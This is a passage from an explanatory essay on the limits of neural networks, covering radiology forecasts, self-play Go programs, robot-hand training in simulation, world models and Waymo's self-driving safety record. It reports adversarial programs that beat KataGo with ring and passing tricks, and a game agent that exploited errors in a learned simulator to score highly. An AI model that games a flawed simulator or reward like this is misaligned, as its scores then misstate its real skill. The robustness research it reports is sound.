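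The miss was partly about perception. Each product typically detects one condition or a few, on one type of scan, whereas a radiologist has to notice whatever is there, including diseases seen once in a career. Udandarao and colleagues found that networks were weakest on such rare concepts. Distribution shift was also a problem. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same systems and 0.82 on those from a third. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Since pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, a network could improve its score by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

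The forecast also failed for reasons that would have applied even if the networks had been perfect. Mousa cites an estimate that radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images. They also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, supervise staff and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Regulators and insurers mostly require a doctor to sign the report, and somebody has to be liable for mistakes. When reading a scan becomes faster and cheaper, doctors may also order more of them, so radiologists may have as much work as before. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

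## Go and robot athletics: practice in simulation

People have to collect photographs and mammograms, and rare ones soon run short. A program that practises in a simulator produces its own examples, so the amount of data depends only on how much computing somebody will pay for. This is the closest anyone has come to meeting Sutskever's condition that the dataset be "large enough". Practice in simulation has produced board-game programs that no person can beat on even terms and, more recently, robots that outrun sprinters.

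### Practice in place of data

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network takes the current situation as input and outputs an action, with some randomness so that it tries different things. After each attempt, a scoring rule assigns the result a number called the reward, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights so that actions from well-rewarded attempts become more likely and the others less likely. Nobody needs to know the right action in advance. A simulator, which is a program that calculates what each action would lead to, allows millions of attempts much faster than real time, and nothing breaks when one fails.

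Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy of the learner. A beginner who only ever played a champion would lose every game and get no hint about which moves were better. Against a copy, the learner wins about half the time, however weak or strong it is, so the reward is always informative. David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, explains the usual procedure in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*:

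1. A network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each plausible next move, together with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search program plays out the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions and continues from the best ones. The move it settles on is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays whole games against itself, searching at every turn.
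4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winner.
5. The better network makes the search stronger, and the loop starts again.

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 after learning partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it started from random moves, was given only the rules, and within 24 hours was superhuman at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Self-play has also worked on newer games such as Generals.io, a fast online strategy game that hides most of the map from each player. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that came first in all ten weekly rankings it appeared in, on a ladder of more than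 14,000 players.

AlphaZero used the same method for its three games but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Self-play therefore shows that a network can learn any given game, but not that the same network can play a new one.

Go is also about as favourable a task as one could design. The rules fit on a page, so the simulator is exact. Both players see the whole board, so missing information doesn't limit how far the error can fall, and nobody disputes who won. Under these conditions, programs now play much better than people. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he had a handicap of two extra stones on the board at the start. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought a person might need six, so the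 gap may be smaller than many believed. Even so, Shin was not confident that two stones would be enough to win consistently.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and it trained only on its own moves so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Like any player, it could only place a stone or pass.

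Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and its attack was far more effective. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

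KataGo lost most of its games against the adversary even when it searched much more. Go researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of the games. The adversary still won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though these two figures come from 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

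The adversary used 14% as much compute as KataGo. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then used the same trick without a computer's help, winning over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Without this trick, Shin, the best human player in the world, needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo.

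Wu explains that the network misjudges groups of stones that loop back on themselves because such loops are very rare in self-play, so it extrapolates from ordinary groups. A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, known as eyes, that the opponent can't fill. Some apparent eyes are false because the opponent can break apart the stones around them. A rule of thumb based on the corner points around an eye usually identifies false eyes, but it fails for looped groups. People also find loops confusing at first, but they usually understand them once somebody explains them.

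### Three defences

The obvious remedy is to practise the rare positions. In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions containing rings, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won almost no games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defence and two others would also stop new adversaries.

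Their second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the defender trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then an adversary trained against the improved defender. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu suspected that such a network learns local rules that fail on large rings. With enough search, the new program reached the level of top human players.

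| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
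| Same network | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% comes from the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the other figures from Tseng and colleagues.)

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and then a rule against repeating an earlier position prevents it from taking a stone back. The adversary that plays this attack needed only 6% of the defender's training compute. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations hardly different and equally easy to stop, but practice against one did not protect the networks against the next.

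The defences did make attacks harder. After the arms race, the separately trained adversary almost never won once the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took little compute. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them, so a way to generate many different attacks with less compute might eventually make a program safe. Robustness would then depend on having enough compute, but nobody knows how many variations there are.

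A later network looks better, although on an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers and trained the network on a million human games. On 24 games that Wang's team had already published, it cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But no adversary had a chance to train against the new network, and Tseng's results show how much that matters. In 2026 KataGo also got a transformer network, and AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's games, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is evidence of better ordinary play rather than better defence against adversaries. In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old ring positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved because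 there are too many combinations to cover by example.

### Average and worst-case competence

A program's average-case competence is the sum of p(o)·w(o) over all opponents, where w(o) is its chance of beating opponent o and p(o) is how often it meets that opponent. Its worst-case competence is the smallest value of w(o). KataGo's average is superhuman, but its worst case is close to zero. Suppose a ring of stones decides one ordinary game in 100,000. Losing all of those games would lower a program's average by only a thousandth of a percentage point. No normal test would detect such a small drop, and it would provide almost no training signal to correct the weakness.

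In theory self-play should also handle the worst case, because idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training stops far short of that, and a program that only plays copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges. An alternative is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this made programs for a fighting game harder to exploit, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

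Wang and colleagues note that many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and apparently none had found the weakness. An optimist can therefore argue that the worst case matters little when nobody is looking for it. Nobody in a kitchen is trying to make a robot fail, but a robot that works in a million kitchens will meet a great many rare situations by accident. The Go results suggest that excellent average performance, even after an enormous amount of practice, is a poor guide to how the robot will handle them.

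### A robot hand in many simulated worlds

A Go simulator reproduces the game exactly, but a robot simulator only approximates the physical robot, so a skill learned in simulation usually works less well on the real machine. Roboticists call this loss the sim-to-real gap. In the best-known attempt to close it, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI taught a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to any requested orientation (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018).

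The real hand was too slow and fragile for the millions of attempts that reinforcement learning needs, so all the training took place in a simulator. The simulator had known errors, including treating fingertips as rigid, although the real ones deform, and turning the joints directly, although tendons pull the real ones. A network trained in one such simulator can depend on its peculiarities. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore used domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics from one attempt to the next, so that the real world looks like one more variation.

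Before each attempt, the simulator picked new values for the physics. The size of the block varied by up to 5%, masses by up to 50% and friction by up to 30%, while joint damping ranged from about a third to three times its measured value. Gravity also changed slightly. The simulator added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes to stand in for effects it did not model, and it varied the lighting, colours and viewpoints of the camera images.

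Let ξ be one complete setting of the physics and R(θ, ξ) the reward that a network with weights θ earns under it. Ordinary training looks for the θ that maximises R(θ, ξ₀), where ξ₀ is the engineers' best guess. Domain randomisation instead maximises the average of R(θ, ξ) over many random settings. The network also has a memory, so it can infer the physics during an attempt. For instance, if the block moves sluggishly at first, it is probably heavy, and the network can adjust.

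The training system generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. In simulation, the hand typically reached 50 orientations in a row, the maximum the test allowed. The real hand reached a median of 13 before it dropped the block or got stuck, and a median of zero without randomisation in training. So the skill transferred only with randomisation, and even then much of it was lost.

A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues moved on to a harder object in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They replaced the hand-picked ranges with automatic domain randomisation, which starts from a single setting and widens each range whenever the network does well enough. Training amounted to 13,000 years of experience, according to VentureBeat. An ordinary program worked out the sequence of turns, and the network moved the fingers to carry them out. Some of the experiments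 used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face.

OpenAI reported that the hand succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 turns and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles, which need 26. A 20% chance over 26 turns corresponds to about 94% per turn if the turns are independent. To solve these scrambles 99% of the time, the hand would have to fail about 150 times less often at each turn. OpenAI had solved the cube in simulation in July 2017, but a year later the real hand could only manipulate a block, and it didn't fully solve the cube until 2019.

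Automatic domain randomisation is still in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) applies it to a simulated hand that must keep turning a large cube to new orientations. After two billion frames of practice, its best method averages 12.3 successes in a row under one shared level of randomisation. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures because the hand, the object and the amount of variation all differ, but turning a cube in the hand is evidently still hard enough to be a research problem.

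### Drones and sprinters

Practice in simulation has worked much better for moving a robot's own body. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their drone Swift had raced three human champions, including two former world champions, through a course of seven gates. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time. Its control network had trained in simulation for about 50 minutes on one workstation. To narrow the sim-to-real gap, the researchers recorded a few real flights, measured how the drone's motion and sensor readings differed from the simulator's predictions, and added those differences to the simulator. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single camera, also beat human champions in a tournament in Abu Dhabi.

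Swift flew on a known course and relied on the surroundings looking much as they had when the researchers collected their data, so a change of lighting could make it fail. It also had not learned to recover from a crash, while human pilots can keep racing after a collision if the drone still flies.

Legged robots have improved just as fast. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds (Understanding AI, 2026). The fastest robot at the previous year's Games took more than 20 seconds, and Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58. Better motors and bodies probably account for part of the gain, but nearly every company that makes humanoid robots now teaches them to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator, according to another article in Understanding AI. The robotics company Skild trained a four-legged robot's controller for the equivalent of 1,000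 years in simulation, and the robot kept walking after engineers sawed its legs in half. Domain randomisation is meant to produce this kind of robustness.

### Why handling objects is harder to simulate

Brian Machado, who runs the robot maker Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is comparatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything". A simulator for a running robot mainly has to model a hard, fixed surface and the robot's own body, which engineers can weigh and measure. If a foot lands slightly wrong, the robot can correct it with the next step. When a robot handles objects, the simulator must also predict how each one will respond, and a small error in that prediction can make the task fail.

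For example, a small error in estimating friction can make a robot drop what it is holding. Suppose two fingertips squeeze a one-kilogram jar from opposite sides, each with a force N. Friction can hold up at most μN at each fingertip, where μ is a number that depends on the two surfaces. The jar weighs about 10 newtons, so the grip holds only if 2μN is at least 10. With μ = 0.5, a force of 10 newtons is just enough. If the real value is 0.45, the same force supports only 9 newtons, and the jar falls and breaks. The same 10% error might have no noticeable effect on a running robot.

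Domain randomisation can address this. If μ varies by 30% in training, the network learns to squeeze hard enough for the lowest value, which takes about 14 newtons. That works for a jar but might crush a paper cup. Randomisation makes the robot safer by training it to act as if conditions were bad, but many objects can only be handled within a narrow range of force.

Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a towel can fold anywhere, and even a coarse model that tracks 100 by 100 points on the cloth needs 30,000 numbers. The simulator must also calculate how those points pull on each other and where the cloth touches itself. Randomising friction or mass can't make up for behaviour the simulator leaves out, because no value of either will make a rigid object fold. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught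 itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* makes the general point that it is nearly impossible for a simulator to reproduce all the physics and materials a robot will meet, and that this matters more as tasks become more complex.

Rewards would be a problem even in a perfect simulator. Self-play always produces a winner, but a robot arm that moves at random might make millions of attempts without driving in a nail, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Developers can give partial rewards for touching the hammer, lifting it and so on, but they must design these anew for each task. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated hand learned nothing useful about hammering from a reward for success alone. With partial rewards it learned in 50 hours, though its technique was awkward. When the researchers added 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and its technique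 was better. Developers can therefore greatly reduce the practice needed by having people provide a small amount of data.

Some researchers still expect training in simulation to work for handling objects if the simulations are varied enough. A group at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot movement in 94,200 different environments. A model trained on this data worked on a real robot for several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. This is considerable progress from OpenAI's work with a single robot hand in a cage. But the group deliberately chose tasks that simulators model well, and it listed inserting parts, cloth, rope, food and fluids as open problems. The result supports the claim about variety for some tasks with rigid objects but doesn't test it on these harder problems.

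### The blind gymnast and learned simulators

Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the weakness of athletic robots the "blind gymnast" problem. According to Hindustan Times, a robot can rehearse a routine in simulation until it performs it superbly, but if a kerb, a wall or a small child gets in the way, it cannot adapt and falls over. The routine shows how well the robot controls its body, but very little about how well it perceives the world.

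Developers can add random kerbs to the simulator, but they can't add obstacles they haven't thought of. Many now hope that world models, neural networks that learn to simulate, will help. A typical world model trains on recorded video together with the actions taken, and learns to predict the next frames from the previous frames and the chosen action. A robot's control network can then practise by choosing actions and receiving the predicted frames in response. The model learns how cloth or gravy behaves from recordings, so nobody has to write equations for them. Companies already use world models to train self-driving cars.

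The best evidence that robots can learn this way comes from experiments on real machines. In 2022 Philipp Wu and colleagues at Berkeley let a four-legged robot build a world model from its own experience and practise inside it. The robot started on its back and learned to stand up and walk in about an hour, without a conventional simulator. The same method taught a robot arm to pick up balls and move them between bins in about eight hours, although this is among the easier object-handling tasks.

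A player trained in simulation can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a player for a video game, in which monsters throw fireballs, entirely inside a learned model of the game. In one version the player averaged about 2,100 points in the model but only about 190 in the real game, because it had found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever forming a fireball. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, much as domain randomisation does, and the player's average in the real game rose to about 1,090, well above the 750 points that counted as solving it. Reinforcement learning can find such errors even in a model that looks convincing to a person, because it rewards whatever works in the simulator, just as the search that trained Wang's adversary rewarded whatever worked against KataGo.

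World models also struggle to simulate situations outside their training data, so they don't remove the need to collect it. They could learn from ordinary video, which is plentiful, but a video of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed or when they began to slip. Recordings of those forces come mostly from robots or from people wearing sensors, and the shortage of these recordings is part of the data gap that the roboticist Ken Goldberg stressed in 2025. A world model trained without them may generate a believable video of a robot holding a jar that a real robot would have dropped.

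## Self-driving cars

Driving avoids most of the contact that makes handling objects hard to simulate, because a car should touch only the road. It is difficult because a driver has to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, interpret a police officer's wave and notice when the puddle ahead is too deep. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009 with the project that became Waymo, now a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, and no other open-ended physical task has been tested in public for as long.

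"Full autonomy" can mean either of two levels on the scale engineers use. A Level 4 car drives without human supervision under certain conditions, such as within one city in ordinary weather. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere and in all conditions. Level 5 cars do not yet exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Level 4 robotaxis now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

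### Four forecasts

Between 2015 and 2019 several people in charge of self-driving projects named dates:

| Who and when | Forecast | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | In late 2019 Waymo served a limited group of riders near Phoenix, mostly with an employee at the wheel |
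| Mark Fields, head of Ford, August 2016 | A mass-produced car without a steering wheel or pedals would carry paying passengers in 2021 | Ford had no such car, and its self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars within five years | Nearly all Lyft rides still had human drivers, and in 2021 Lyft sold its self-driving unit |
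| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none, and its first paid robotaxi rides came in June 2025 |

Urmson presented his date as a goal for his team, but the other three made plain predictions. All four had inside knowledge and good reasons to sound confident. In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions of much slower progress.

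The forecasters were right that a computer could drive, but they misjudged how long it would take to turn a car that drives well in one place into a business that works in many. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, close to Urmson's date, but took two more years to reach San Francisco and another year to reach Los Angeles.

### The long tail

By 2010 Google's cars had completed ten Californian routes of 100 miles each without a person taking over, but this was too little driving to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated that human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about one every 250,000 miles. A car that makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles would have to improve 2,500-fold to match that. If the error rate is inversely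 proportional to the square root of the amount of data, this would take about 6 million times as much data.

The improvement is slow because of the long tail of rare situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a mattress in the road or a horse in the bus lane, and each comes up once every 10 million miles on average. A car will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. If a situation occurs at a rate of p per mile, the chance that N miles of recordings don't contain it is e^(-pN). A developer would therefore miss about 37% of the 1,000 kinds after recording 10 million miles, and practically none after 100 million.

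Now suppose there are another 100,000 kinds of situation that each come up once in a billion miles. Together they are as common as the first group, so a car also meets one of these every 10,000 miles. After 100 million miles of recording, the developer has still missed about 90% of them. Nobody knows how many such groups real traffic has. A good network doesn't need to have seen every situation, because it may treat a mattress like any other large obstacle. How much data driving requires therefore depends on both how well networks generalise and how many rare situations there are, and both have to be measured.

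### Waymo's scaling study

The largest published measurement, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used about 500,000 hours of human driving (447,000 in its detailed breakdown). A network used five seconds of traffic data to predict how eight road users, usually including the Waymo car, would move over the next 11 seconds. Its input was a list prepared by Waymo's perception software, rather than camera images, and gave the position, speed and size of each road user, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights. The network picked each small movement from a fixed set of options, much as a language model picks the next word.

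Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, at seven levels of compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large network on few examples or a small one on many, and the best choice lies in between. The best network size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to C^0.44, where C is compute, so with ten times the compute, the network should be about 4.3 times as large and see about 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues summarise this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as data, so 10% more data goes with a network about 15% larger.

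With the same computing power, the best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and needed correspondingly more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is straight ahead, so it takes a great many examples to include enough of the less common manoeuvres.

The prediction error fell as a power law in computing power, and adding an irreducible error term significantly improved the fit. Some of that error is unavoidable, since nobody can know which way a hesitating pedestrian will go. But some may also come from the limited dataset, overlap between the examples, or details that the perception software left out, such as where the pedestrian is looking.

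The most important test was in closed loop, where small errors can build up. Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained each network further to follow a route, then let it drive in 30-second simulated scenarios. Ten times a second, the network produced 128 possible plans. A simple rule picked one that was close to the others and made good progress, and the car followed it for a tenth of a second. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

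Failures fell as computing power rose, so the better predictions led to better driving. But Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their range of computing power, a little over a hundredfold, is too small to establish a power law for failures. Some failures were also harmless, since a car that waits longer at a junction than a person did isn't necessarily dangerous. Waymo's announcement of the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, makes a stronger claim, that developers can "begin to know with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will improve performance. The study supports this for simulated driving over the range it tested, but it doesn't show how much data would bring crashes down to a particular rate.

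The study also found a cheaper source of data. Networks trained only on the movements of other road users could predict how the Waymo car would move. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. However, Waymo's cars made all of these observations, so it is unclear whether recordings from ordinary cameras would work as well.

### Nvidia's plateau

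A study at Nvidia had a less encouraging result. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained an end-to-end network, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds directly from camera images. They doubled the training data nine times, from 16 to 8,192 hours, using recordings from more than ten countries.

In open loop, the network kept improving with more data, but more and more slowly. Its average error in predicting the car's position three seconds ahead fell from 0.936 metres with 4,096 hours of data to 0.912 metres with 8,192. Naumann and colleagues estimated that another 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. According to their fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7%. But this limit depended partly on the network. A network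 with 31.5 million weights instead of 18.4 million matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data.

In closed loop, the improvement stopped much earlier. The networks drove in a realistic simulator on two stretches of highway with little traffic, where the main challenge was to stay in lane. The average distance before the car left the road rose until the training data reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre as the data grew to 8,192 hours. Larger networks didn't help, nor did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the compounding errors of imitation learning, and recommend adding corrections with DAgger or training in closed loop.

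The two studies tested very different systems, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Waymo had about 55 times as much data as Nvidia. Its networks also received a clean description of the scene and the last five seconds of movement, while Nvidia's deliberately simple network received only the current images and the car's speed, acceleration and planned manoeuvre. Nvidia's network was also trained on real images but tested on simulated ones. Scale may therefore improve closed-loop driving only once the inputs and the planning method are good enough. Nvidia's test was too narrow to show that end-to-end driving is limited to one kilometre, since Tesla's cars, which use the same general approach, go much further.

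### How many miles prove safety

Simulated failures help engineers, but regulators and passengers care most about deaths, which are rare even with human drivers. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet of self-driving cars must drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. They used the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

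If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(-rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, the testers need a distance at which a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(-rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r = 2.996/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover 275 million miles. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it is about 578 million. A fleet with one fifth of the human death rate could still fail by bad luck, because it has a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. If the developer changes the software halfway, the miles driven before the change are weaker evidence about the cars now on the road.

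Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, and it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. But its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles in San Francisco, including a stopped, empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed him. Other drivers seem to have caused both deaths, but the death rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of who was at fault. If Waymo's deaths are counted the same way, it has not yet driven far enough to pass the test.

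The number of miles needed also depends on which human rate is used. The figure of 1.09 covers all American roads. In Teoh and colleagues' data for city streets without freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate counts every vehicle in a crash, so it isn't the same measure, but 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough for a comparison with it.

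Less severe crashes are more common, so researchers can compare their rates much sooner. Waymo's figures imply that its cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. That gap is too large to be due to chance and is strong evidence that the cars are safer overall, though it doesn't directly measure the death rate.

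### Waymo's record

Waymo has grown quickly. At the start of September 2026, it operated in 14 cities by one count (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and in 13 metropolitan areas by another (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In October, Lambert (2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*) reported that the company had expanded its coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. It is also preparing services in London, Munich and Singapore.

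In spring 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week across the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). In California, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, a record, according to state regulator figures reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars carried no passenger for 47.9% of their miles there.

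The best independent evidence on safety is the IIHS study of July 2026, which covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The main problem was that robotaxi companies had to report even slight scrapes, while people often don't report real crashes. So Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 robotaxi crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Including doubtful cases, which they counted as yes, 22% of the crashes met this standard.

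Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. The researchers judged that the Waymo was clearly not the main cause of 54 of the 64 crashes. The overall rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there, too few for a reliable comparison.

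The comparison may favor Waymo for several reasons. Almost half of its crashes were on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars drove more on slow streets. About half the Waymos that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and sleepy drivers, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. The study had no fatal Waymo crash, but at the human rate only about one would be expected in 50 million miles.

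Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its 271.3 million miles. IIHS's estimate is almost the same, at 81%, but the two use quite different methods. In San Francisco, Waymo compares itself with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to account for unreported crashes and for the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they have a large effect on the result. It matters more that Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers under both methods.

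### Floods, roadworks and crowds

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, then drove into the water. The car had recognised the hazard well enough to slow down, so the failure was at least partly one of control. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its cars, which in practice meant changing their software and operations. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators put the defect rate at 100% because every car had the same fault. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and changed its maps while it worked on a lasting fix.

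Errors around roadworks have proved harder to fix. In June 2026 Waymo issued another recall because cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had recalled its whole fleet, by then 4,488 cars, for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Both problems involve temporary instructions that override the map and the usual rules.

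Crowds cause similar trouble. In February 2024 a Waymo drove into a Lunar New Year celebration in San Francisco's Chinatown, where people surrounded it, smashed its windows and set it on fire. A local driver would probably have avoided the street. That decision depends much less on steering than on knowing what day it is and what a street full of fireworks means.

Another weakness is that a fleet with an excellent average can still fail badly on one day, because all its cars run the same software and depend on the same staff. This happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that this is right. When lights went out across the city, many cars sent requests at once and the staff fell behind. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*,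 cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they don't all make the same one at the same moment. However, Waymo can correct a fault in every car with one update, which is impossible with human drivers.

### Waymo's design and Tesla's

Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser light. They also use detailed maps that the company prepares before it starts service in a new area. Large neural networks interpret the scene and propose a path, and a separate system checks the path before the car follows it. In uncertain situations, the car can request help from remote staff, who answer questions or suggest a route while the car's software continues to control the steering and brakes. In December 2025 Waymo argued that this combination was necessary because a driverless car must be demonstrably safe, and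 that a plain end-to-end network would be hard to check.

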